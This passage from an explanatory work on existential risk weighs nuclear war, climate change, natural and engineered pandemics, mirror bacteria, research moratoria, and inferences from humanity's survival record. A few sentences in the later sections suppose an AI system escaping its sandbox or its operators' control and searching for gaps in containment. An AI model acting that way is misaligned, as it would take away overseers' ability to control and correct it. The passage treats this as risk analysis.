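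There is much less evidence about whether civilisation would collapse. A large war would be an existential threat, in the political sense, to the states that fought it, since it could destroy their governments and industry. Elsewhere, the outcome would depend on whether ports, banks and power grids kept working, which few researchers have studied. Some trams were running again in Hiroshima three days after the bomb, but the city could get help from the rest of Japan. After a war that destroyed hundreds of cities, there might be nobody able to help.

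Whether nuclear war is an existential risk, as Bostrom and Ord define it, depends on whether the survivors could recover. In Xia's worst case, fewer than 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation survive, about as many as the world had in the nineteenth century. They would have books, tools and plenty of scrap metal, which is some reason to expect them to rebuild. But they would also depend on supplies that no longer arrived. New Zealand, for example, might be able to feed itself, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and would soon run short of fuel for tractors. Most simulations end after 15 or 20 years, so they provide little information about the climate in which later generations would live. There has never been much evidence for or against Kahn's confident view that a country could rebuild within a century.

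Extinction is the outcome with the least support. *Extinction of the human species* judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly, which is consistent with forecasters' low estimates. Even in Xia's worst case, around a billion people survive, many of them in southern countries that nobody would have much reason to bomb. To kill them all, a war would have to lead to something else, such as the release of an engineered disease, or cause environmental damage that current models miss. The second possibility is hard to dismiss completely because researchers noticed nuclear winter so late.

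## Climate change and pandemics as existential threats

A large nuclear war could cool the planet within weeks, while greenhouse gases are warming it over decades. Many politicians call climate change an existential threat too, though not all of them mean that it could kill everyone.

### Islands, presidents and judges

When small island states call climate change an existential threat, they mean it almost literally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people on nine low coral islands in the Pacific. Under a treaty signed in 2023, Australia lets up to 280 Tuvaluans move there each year and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state regardless of how sea-level rise affects its land. When the first ballot for places closed in July 2025, applicants and their family members made up more than 80% of the population.

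Coral islands can grow even as the sea rises, however. Paul Kench and colleagues compared old aerial photographs with satellite images and found that Tuvalu's land area grew by 2.9% between 1971 and 2014, because waves had piled up sand and broken coral. New sand does not keep salt water out of wells or storm waves out of houses, and the sea is now rising faster. Tuvalu could become uninhabitable long before it is submerged.

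Other leaders use the phrase to mean a threat to everyone. António Guterres of the UN has called climate change an "existential threat", and Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, objects to his claim that we are "firmly on track to an unlivable world". In September 2023 President Joe Biden said that warming above 1.5°C was the only existential threat even more frightening than nuclear war. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. One hot year does not mean that the long-term average has passed 1.5°C. Humanity's survival does not depend on that threshold, which is a target governments agreed in Paris in 2015, and the harm from warming grows gradually both below and above it.

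The International Court of Justice has also used the phrase. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, in a request sponsored by 132 countries, asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges replied unanimously on 23 July 2025. In the text published by the United Nations, they note that some states fear for their existence. They list melting ice, floods, droughts, the loss of certain species and the spread of disease, and say that these consequences underscore "the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". Near the end they call it "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life".

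The judges did not define "existential". Nothing on their list would kill everyone, and the remark about all forms of life goes further than the scientific reports they relied on. Their legal conclusions did not depend on the word. They found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and harm can be significant while falling far short of threatening anyone's existence.

In 1996 the same court considered whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons. It could not decide whether a state could do so in self-defence when its survival was at stake, so a threat to a state's existence might have permitted something that the law otherwise forbids. In 2025 the word "existential" only described how serious the problem was and had no such legal effect.

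According to IISD (2025), the judges also said that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of the things that made it a state, such as its territory. So Tuvalu might keep its UN seat even after its last resident had left. When its leaders speak of an existential threat, they mostly mean the threat to their home and way of life, which a court cannot preserve.

### How much warming to expect

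The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published the first two projections below in November 2025. The others are best estimates for 2081–2100 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

| Assumption | Warming by about 2100 |
|---|---|
| Governments keep their current policies | 2.8°C |
| Governments carry out their pledges in full | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| Very low emissions | 1.4°C |
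| Very high emissions | 4.4°C |

UNEP's figure for current policies had been 3.1°C a year earlier. Some of the drop to 2.8°C came from a change of method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel about 0.1°C of it. Each figure is a level that warming has only a two-in-three chance of staying below, so if current policies continue, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of more than 2.8°C.

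### The dispute over extreme warming

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. It defines extreme climate change as warming of at least 3°C by 2100, and cites searches of IPCC reports which found that such temperatures get less attention than their likelihood deserves. It attributes this partly to the Paris targets, which drew research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly to scientists' fear of seeming alarmist.

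They argue that changes in climate played a part in the collapse of some earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. Global warming could lead to wars or help diseases spread. It could damage harvests, water supplies and economies at the same time, with each failure making the others worse. It could also leave people too weak to recover from another disaster. In one study they cite, the chance that the top four maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their production in a given year rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C.

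*Climate Endgame* calls for research and does not estimate the probability of extinction. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) welcomed it but noted that it contained no new data or answers.

*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) replies that climate research already gives the extremes too much attention. About half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on the effects of climate change were of the highest ones, which many researchers now consider implausible. Kemp's team had used a somewhat lower scenario to estimate that about 2 billion people might live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. Burgess et al. object that even this scenario assumes no climate policy and a world that still depends heavily on coal in 2100.

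They prefer a middle scenario, with warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C. Studies of such warming estimate an economic loss of 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, the average person in most countries would be more than twice as rich as today. They also warn that fear can do harm. Forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

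Later work supports them on emissions. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, and they left out the old highest-emissions pathway because cheaper renewable energy and new policies had made it implausible.

But emissions are only part of the dispute. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accept that the highest emissions look unlikely. They answer that the planet might respond more strongly than expected, and that a fragile society might collapse after moderate warming. They divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they calculate, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

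1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

This sum assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions do not kill people if the climate barely responds to them, and a fragile society may survive if the weather stays mild. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail independently, the chance would be 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. The true probability is presumably somewhere between these two figures, since failures in one layer make failures in the next more likely, but the range is so wide that the calculation is of little use. The reply is better on forecasts of economic losses, since a forecast based on moderate warming and working institutions can't show what happens if the institutions fail.

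### Heat alone, or heat with war and famine

Climate change could directly cause human extinction only if heat made the whole planet unliveable. People die if the air stays so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools them. In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would begin to cross this limit with about 7°C of global warming, and that most of the places where people now live would cross it with 11 or 12°C. Later experiments suggest that the human limit is lower than they assumed. Even so, cold regions and high mountains would remain habitable at global temperatures far above any current projection. About 56 million years ago, the planet warmed by 5 or 6°C over thousands of years, and early primates spread across the northern continents.

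Climate change may bring surprises. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which very high carbon dioxide levels break up the low clouds that shade the oceans, adding about 8°C of warming. They call such effects largely speculative, and the emissions needed now look much less likely.

Climate change more plausibly poses an existential threat indirectly, by making another danger more likely or more severe. India and Pakistan both depend on rivers in the Indus basin, which are partly fed by glaciers. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack, India suspended the treaty that divides the water, and the two countries exchanged missile strikes the next month. A water shortage would give these two nuclear powers another reason to fight, although climate change did not cause the 2025 crisis.

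The evidence suggests that climate has been a minor cause of war so far. In a 2019 study by Katharine Mach and colleagues, experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty and weak governments mattered far more, but expected the influence of climate to grow.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example of a risk multiplier, that climate change raises the chance of a major nuclear war this century from 10% to 12%, and that one such war in a hundred would lead to extinction. Climate change then adds two percentage points to the risk of a war that might kill billions, but only 0.02 points to the risk of extinction. Anyone who lists nuclear war and climate change as separate dangers has to decide which of them to count this added risk under, or they will count it twice.

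Climate change could therefore plausibly contribute to a global catastrophe, but it is unlikely to end humanity by itself. It may have a greater effect by reducing the chance of recovery. Survivors of a nuclear war would find it harder to farm if the climate no longer suited their crops and cities.

### Gates's memo

Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate* in October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil. Gates (2025) wrote that climate change is serious but that governments should not cut money for health and development to pay for reducing emissions. He also wrote that global warming "will not lead to humanity's demise", as quoted by Aton (2025) in *Bill Gates soft-pedals on climate in new memo*. Smith (2025), in *Bill Gates says a ‘doomsday’ outlook on climate is driving people to*, reports that Gates argued this outlook was drawing resources away from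 measures that would do more for human welfare.

President Donald Trump announced that he had won the "War on the Climate Change Hoax" and falsely claimed that Gates had admitted being completely wrong. In *Climate Gates*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued that publishing the memo was wrong because this reaction was entirely predictable.

In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, Hulme (2025) restates Gates's first point as a claim that the risk is real but relative, and "not existential". This is probably right as a prediction about extinction, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. A vaccine programme may save more lives per dollar than a solar farm, but we would have to compare the two to find out, even if climate change could kill only a million people. Trump's reaction also shows a drawback of applying the phrase "existential threat" too broadly. If people have heard for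 years that a danger is existential, an opponent can treat the news that it will not end humanity as proof that it was never a danger.

### What share of humanity have pandemics killed?

Pandemics have come closer than any recorded war to killing a tenth of humanity in a few years. The estimates below are rough, especially for the fourteenth century, because few usable records survive from outside Europe and the Middle East.

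| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 25 to 50 million in Europe, unknown elsewhere | Perhaps 5 to 15% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17 to 100 million, often put at 50 million | 1 to 5%, often put at 3% |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | 15 to 30 million, including unreported deaths | 0.2 to 0.4% |

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, perhaps more. A disease that killed a tenth of the world today would kill about 830 million people. England took roughly three centuries to regain its pre-plague population, yet its government and farms kept going, and wages rose because workers were scarce.

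Some populations have suffered worse. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimate that the population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the century after Columbus arrived. Smallpox and measles caused much of the death toll, but the survivors also faced conquest, forced labour and hunger, and disease alone would probably have killed fewer people.

### Why disease seldom kills a whole species

An infection that passes from person to person runs short of people. As victims die or recover, each sick person meets fewer who can still catch the disease, and eventually the chain breaks. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where contacts also become rarer as people die, the share *s* of people who never catch the disease satisfies

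s = e^(−R(1 − s))

R is the number of people each sick person infects at the start of the outbreak. If R is 3, about 6% of people escape infection, or 490 million at today's population. If R is 10, about 380,000 people escape infection and would survive even if the disease killed everyone it infected. The model overstates the spread in one way, because it assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else and no one isolates.

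Hiding from a pandemic can work very well. In 1918 a ship carried influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of it. People also vary genetically, so some may resist an infection that kills others.

Disease occasionally drives a species to extinction. Katherine Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that it had contributed to fewer than 4% of recorded extinctions since 1500. Ship rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in about 1899, and the two native rat species died out within roughly a decade, apparently from a parasite the ship rats carried. A fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians has done far more damage. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which had probably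 died out.

The native rats lived on one small island, so they had nowhere to escape to. The fungus can infect many species and survive for a time in water, so it does not disappear when its victims become rare. Humans have the advantage of living almost everywhere, but a pathogen that could live without them could still infect people after it stopped spreading from person to person.

### Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

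Natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone who designed a germ as a weapon could try to make it both contagious and deadly, and could release it in many cities at once. That is the main reason Toby Ord and many others rate engineered pandemics as far more dangerous than natural ones.

Biological weapons are difficult to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with either. It turned to nerve gas and murdered 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Soviet Union did produce biological weapons, but its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people. A government also has to fear that a contagious weapon will spread back into its own country.

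The most alarming possibility, mirror bacteria, does not come from a weapons programme. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about these bacteria in the journal Science. Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

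Much of the immune system works by fitting its molecules to the shape of an invader's, and some of its enzymes must cut up foreign proteins before other cells can recognise them. These enzymes would have trouble cutting mirror proteins, so an infection might grow with little resistance. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water and infect people, animals and crops, so the threat resembles the amphibian fungus more than influenza.

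Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought that doing so was at least a decade away and would need large investments. It is also uncertain how well one would survive outside a laboratory, because many of the nutrients bacteria eat have a handedness too. Tests on individual mirror molecules support the worry about immunity, but nobody can safely test the whole organism.

The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. One signatory, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped. Stopping was easier for her than it would have been for an industry, because there were no customers, no products and no rival about to finish first.

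### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons suggests that attackers' lack of practical skill protects the public, so people worry that AI might supply that skill. In a 2025 written test of laboratory problem-solving, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. But someone with good advice may still make mistakes in the lab.

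Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

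| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only about four people with AI and five without it completed the workflow, so the main result shows no benefit. The AI group did better at four of the five separate tasks and tended to get further through the steps, but none of the differences in success was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate.

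This trial is the best direct evidence, and it counts against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may know which questions to ask, or about teams that have years to practise. Developers have released much stronger models since. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with each generation, and each repetition takes months.

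### The pause on recombinant DNA

People who want to pause AI often cite biologists' decision in 1974 to pause some of their own experiments. It began with a plan by Paul Berg of Stanford University to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

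By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and insert it into bacteria fairly easily. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have used DNA from tumour viruses. Some critics thought the letter sensational. Berg later wrote, as quoted by Vermeer, that the pause was "universally observed" in universities and companies.

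The Asilomar conference followed in February 1975. Most participants were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials came too. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They thought a few experiments should not go ahead. The American government turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

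The pause held for several reasons. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of their leaders knew one another. Most depended on public grants, so a government could cut off anyone who refused to cooperate. The scientists had to settle a narrow technical question about how to contain certain bacteria in the laboratory, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. The scientists had to wait only about seven months for an answer, and no industry yet stood to lose money.

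The agreement was among scientists who published their research, and it could not bind those who worked in secret. Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting, and their delegation said that a politically divided world could still have "an undivided scientific community". At the time, their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that went on to work with anthrax, plague and smallpox.

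In January 2012, influenza researchers began a similar but smaller pause, stopping work on making bird flu more transmissible between mammals. They planned to resume after 60 days but waited a year. Again, few laboratories were involved, and the purpose was to settle safety rules.

### Why genome editing was harder to pause

In 2015 scientists called for a halt to human germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its future children can inherit. A new tool, CRISPR, had made editing cheap and precise. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. His work broke Chinese regulations, and he later spent three years in prison. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew what he was doing and did not stop him.

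Scientists again proposed a global moratorium in 2019, this time on heritable gene editing, but many of their leading colleagues thought it unhelpful, unlike in 1974. Far more people could now do the work, and they could hide it more easily in a fertility clinic. Scientists also disagreed about whether parents should choose their children's genes, which better laboratories could not settle. Researchers can work on accuracy to reduce the risk of a faulty edit, but a pause has no natural end if the objection is to parents making that choice at all.

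The failure was only partial, since by 2020 about 70 countries had prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and He Jiankui's prosecution probably deterred others. But in 2025 investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company that studies embryo editing and says it will not proceed until the method is safe.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Germline editing, since 2015 | Frontier AI |
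|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it? | A small number of laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | A few companies, with others not far behind |
| What would a pause settle? | How to contain modified bacteria | Whether anyone should alter inherited DNA | How to control systems that nobody fully understands |
| How long would it last? | About seven months | No agreed end | Six months, in the 2023 proposal |
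| How much money is at stake? | Little at the time | A growing amount | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |

Frontier AI is most like recombinant DNA in the first row and least like it in the last. The 2023 proposal copied Asilomar's short deadline, but its six months were not tied to any question that researchers expected to answer in that time. A pause would be closer to the one on recombinant DNA if it applied to a particular experiment and ended when developers passed a particular test, such as showing that an agent could not escape its sandbox. Even then, the companies would be giving up far more than Berg did, and unlike him they have shareholders to answer to.

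### Speed, intent and reversibility

Climate change gives people decades of notice. UNEP's yearly projections of warming have fallen since 2015, partly because governments changed their policies. COVID-19 reached most of the world's countries within about three months of the first reports, while the first fully tested vaccines took about a year, a record. An escaped AI system could move faster than either, since software can spread without a human host or physical transport. But building a frontier model takes months in large data centres, which gives governments some of the warning they would lack after an escape.

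The dangers also differ in whether anyone, or anything, is trying to cause harm. Nobody burns coal to warm the planet, so governments can negotiate over warming as an unwanted by-product. A natural virus mutates, but it cannot study a quarantine for gaps, as a terrorist could. AI might help the terrorist, and an AI agent outside its operators' control might look for gaps itself. Experience with natural pandemics could therefore make both engineered diseases and AI seem easier to contain than they are.

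Much of the harm from climate change is close to permanent. If emissions stopped tomorrow, temperatures would stay roughly where they are for centuries and the sea would keep rising. The International Court of Justice said that states may be unable to restore what they have damaged. Pandemics usually end as people become immune, though a pandemic caused by mirror bacteria might not. Whether an AI model can be stopped depends on where it is. A company can shut down a model on its own servers much more easily than anyone can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but a model that people have downloaded would be hard to eliminate, like mirror bacteria that had spread into the soil.

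## The argument that humanity has survived every earlier technology

Some people argue that humanity will probably survive AI because it has survived plagues, the nuclear arms race and many inventions that frightened people when they were new. This argument by analogy draws on many cases, which seems to make it stronger than a comparison with the bomb or the gun alone.

### The record of false alarms

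Andreessen (2023) gives the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He writes that every important new technology, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic in which people convinced one another that it would destroy society or the world. He relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper articles. Typewriters and air travel also alarmed people, according to Daily Maverick's account of the archive.

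Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have had bad effects, and he does not claim that a panic proves a technology safe. He says that panic makes real problems harder to confront. His argument is strongest as a claim that we can learn little from alarm about whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose that one technology in 100 is gravely dangerous, and that people panic about all the gravely dangerous ones and half of the others. A panic then raises the probability that a technology is gravely dangerous from 1% to only about 2%. This is a good answer to someone whose only evidence is that many people are afraid, but a poor one to someone who can explain how the harm would happen, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did.

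Detailed forecasts by experts have failed too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in that decade. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, and the food available per person has risen. Ehrlich had underestimated new varieties of wheat and rice. With more fertiliser and irrigation, the new wheat helped raise India's harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. William and Paul Paddock made a similar forecast in *Famine 1975!* (1967). They wanted the United States to stop sending food to India because they thought the country was beyond saving, but stopping would have caused some of the deaths they predicted.

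These mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster by a certain date. They are weaker evidence about the risks of new technologies, because Ehrlich feared population growth, and technology averted the disaster he predicted.

In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. The physiologist Yandell Henderson did so in 1925, when he warned that lead in petrol would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using it before the public noticed. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that careless use would produce resistant bacteria, and by one estimate such bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Neither problem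 came close to ending humanity. But a collection of foolish predictions leaves out the good ones, so it is no guide to how often alarm is justified.

Andreessen adds that this is not the first panic about AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might fail to stop a machine that acted faster than they could. No machine then could do much harm of this kind, so the decades that passed without such harm did not test his warning.

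### The year-2000 bug

The hardest case to classify is the year-2000 computer bug. To save memory, early programmers stored each year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Some specialists feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail at midnight. By one estimate, companies and governments worldwide spent $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

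Some systems did fail. The Pentagon lost information from some of its spy satellites for a few hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were sent incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures show that the bug could do harm where nobody had fixed it.

People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia, which started late and spent much less than the United States, also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right. Programmers found and fixed many faults that would have caused trouble, but the experience of countries that did little suggests that civilisation would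 not have collapsed without the repairs.

A warning may look mistaken afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Calling the millennium bug a false alarm assumes that the outcome would have been much the same if nobody had listened. That assumption would clearly be wrong for the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage it. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering.

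The year-2000 bug was also unusually easy to prepare for. Programmers knew the date, understood the fault and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers have no such test for loss of control.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk that someone will is *p* each year, independent of other years. The chance of 81 years without such use is then (1 − *p*)^81.

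| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

The record is fairly good evidence against a 3% yearly risk of nuclear war, since at that rate we would have had to be lucky to get this far. But someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Yet nuclear war over the next century is unlikely if the yearly risk is 0.1% and more likely than not if it is 1%.

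The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula, now called the rule of succession, for estimating a chance from a record like this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no nuclear use in 81 years, the rule puts the chance of use next year at 1 ÷ 83, or about 1.2%, and the chance of use within the next 100 years at about 55%. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so in 1945 it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear use within a year. It also ignores everything we know about causes. Laplace used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident.

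Applied to inventions, the same rule is less reassuring than Andreessen might expect. If humanity has survived 100 important technologies, the chance that the next one destroys it is 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. That is higher than the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction by AI before 2100. Someone who counted only technologies that could kill many millions of people might find three, which would make the chance one in five. Neither figure is a serious estimate, and they differ only because the first count includes harmless inventions such as the typewriter.

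### How near were the near misses?

Counting the years without nuclear war gives calm years and dangerous ones the same weight. The most dangerous year was probably 1962. On 27 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of this story.

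Even people at the centre of the crisis disagreed about the danger. President Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought the risk might have been as large as one in 100.

The other famous case is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says in *The Man Who Saved the World* that his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war.

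Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), a research project run by the arms control specialist Pavel Podvig, disputes this. Podvig says that Soviet forces were built to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, whereas people who tell the story usually assume that the Soviet Union planned to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. If Podvig is right, a false alarm would not have been enough to start a war, because no American warheads would have landed. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, thought that Soviet leaders who had heard of an attack and had only minutes to decide would have retaliated.

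A similar dispute concerns that November, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the Soviet Union may have feared a real attack, but the historian Simon Miles has argued that its leaders did not.

Resolving these disputes could help us choose between the two yearly risks, which the quiet years cannot separate. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents since 1945. If each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk was about 0.12% a year, and if each had a 10% chance, it was about 1.2%. Historians who study Soviet launch procedures can therefore improve our estimate more than another quiet decade would. Near misses are also some evidence of safety, since somebody caught the mistake each time, but they are reassuring only if that person's successor would have caught it too.

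### Histories that nobody can observe

People would survive even a terrible nuclear war and could record it, but nobody could look back on human extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that when people estimate risks from the past, they systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

One of their examples is a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given period. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People are also alive on the 500 planets with no eruption, so there are 550 planets where someone can study the rocks. Only 50 of the 550, or one in 11, will show signs of an eruption, so people who estimated the risk from those signs would put it at one in 11, when the true chance is five and a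 half times as high.

In a well-known example, someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes catches only large fish, but should not conclude that the pond has no small ones. Similarly, people who find no fatal disasters in their past should perhaps not conclude that such disasters are rare.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison between humanity's survival and a catch from a net whose holes are too large to hold small fish. He points out that the reason for the large holes matters. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are themselves evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks that humanity's survival is likewise evidence that the risk is low.

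If the supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, humanity survives ten periods only about 0.25% of the time. If the chance is one in 11, humanity survives 43% of the time. People who know that their ancestors survived ten periods therefore have a strong reason to favor the lower chance before they examine the geological record. When they do examine it, they should raise their estimate, because survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than average. Thomas shows that these two corrections cancel, so if the record is long enough, the frequency people observe is close to the true one.

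He compares this to a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. The man's dog sometimes barks at heads, but it stays quiet throughout. The silence suggests that there were few heads, but once the man has counted them, it gives him no further information about the coin. Similarly, once people have counted the volcano's eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives them no further information about how often it erupts.

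Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so she can treat humanity's survival as ordinary evidence. Thomas thinks the people on Earth should reach the same conclusion as the Martian, because they know the same facts about the volcano.

His argument is persuasive, though he admits that one step is controversial. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of people who ever exist depends on chance. Even if he is right, he has shown only that we may take the record at face value, and for nuclear weapons that record is just 81 years long. The selection effect hardly matters for nuclear weapons, since most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people alive to notice them.

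### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Our species has a much longer record against natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use it to limit the combined risk from all of them, including any that scientists have not discovered. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

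e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of one in 87,000 would give a 10% chance, so the real risk is probably below that too. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the same 10% standard lowers the limit to one in 870,000. Other evidence is consistent with these limits. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lasted more than 1.7 million years, and an asteroid at least five kilometres wide hits Earth only about once in 6 million years.

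Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered the selection effect. Perhaps a species needs a very long time to develop science, in which case any species able to study its past will find a long one, however dangerous its planet is. They found that this effect usually changes the limits very little. On a dangerous planet, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, before disaster struck, and would look back on a short past. The limits fail only if science almost never arrives much sooner than it did for us. They think this is implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks this check was unnecessary, but he accepts the original limits.

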